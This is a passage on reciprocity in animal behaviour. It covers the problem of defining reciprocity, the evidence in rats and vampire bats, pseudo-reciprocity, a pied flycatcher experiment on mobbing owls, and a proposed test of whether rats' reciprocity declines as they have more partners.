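A definition can also be too broad. If reciprocity meant any correlation between help given and help received, two animals that merely spend time together would qualify. Carter and Wilkinson require that individuals help partners that reciprocate and withhold help from those that don't. An animal can meet this definition without counting anything, but it must respond to what its partner does. By this standard, the evidence for rats is fairly strong, while the evidence for vampire bats was still incomplete in 2013.

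Other disagreements are factual, so a better definition wouldn't resolve them. *Game theory in biology* cites a review which concluded that firm evidence of reciprocity in animal societies is rare and that other explanations matter more. One of these is pseudo-reciprocity, where an animal helps a partner because it benefits from something the partner then does in its own interest. The partner gains nothing by cheating, so the helper doesn't need to keep track of the partner's behavior.

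An experiment with pied flycatchers shows how hard it can be to choose between such explanations. In the experiment, as Stevens and Duque describe it, an owl appeared near a pair's nest, and one neighbouring pair helped drive it away while another did not. An hour later, owls appeared at both neighbours' nests. Of the 32 pairs tested, 30 helped the neighbours that had helped them, two stayed at their own nest, and none helped the neighbours that had not.

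*Game theory in biology* suggests that birds may join a mob for their own benefit. Joining is less risky than starting an attack, and a successful mob drives the owl out of the area. This explains why a flycatcher would help, but not why it would choose the neighbours that had helped it. Without reciprocity, the birds would need another reason to prefer those neighbours. For example, those neighbours might have mobbed the owl more vigorously, which would have made joining them safer.

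None of these experiments tests whether animals stop reciprocating when they have too many partners to remember. Schweinfurth and Call proposed comparing animals that have few partners with animals that have many. Kettler and colleagues tested rats with four partners, but wild colonies can include more than 150 rats. In the human recall experiments, people made more errors as the number of partners grew. An experiment that gave rats four, ten and twenty partners, with the same delay before each test, could show whether their reciprocity also declines as the number of partners grows.
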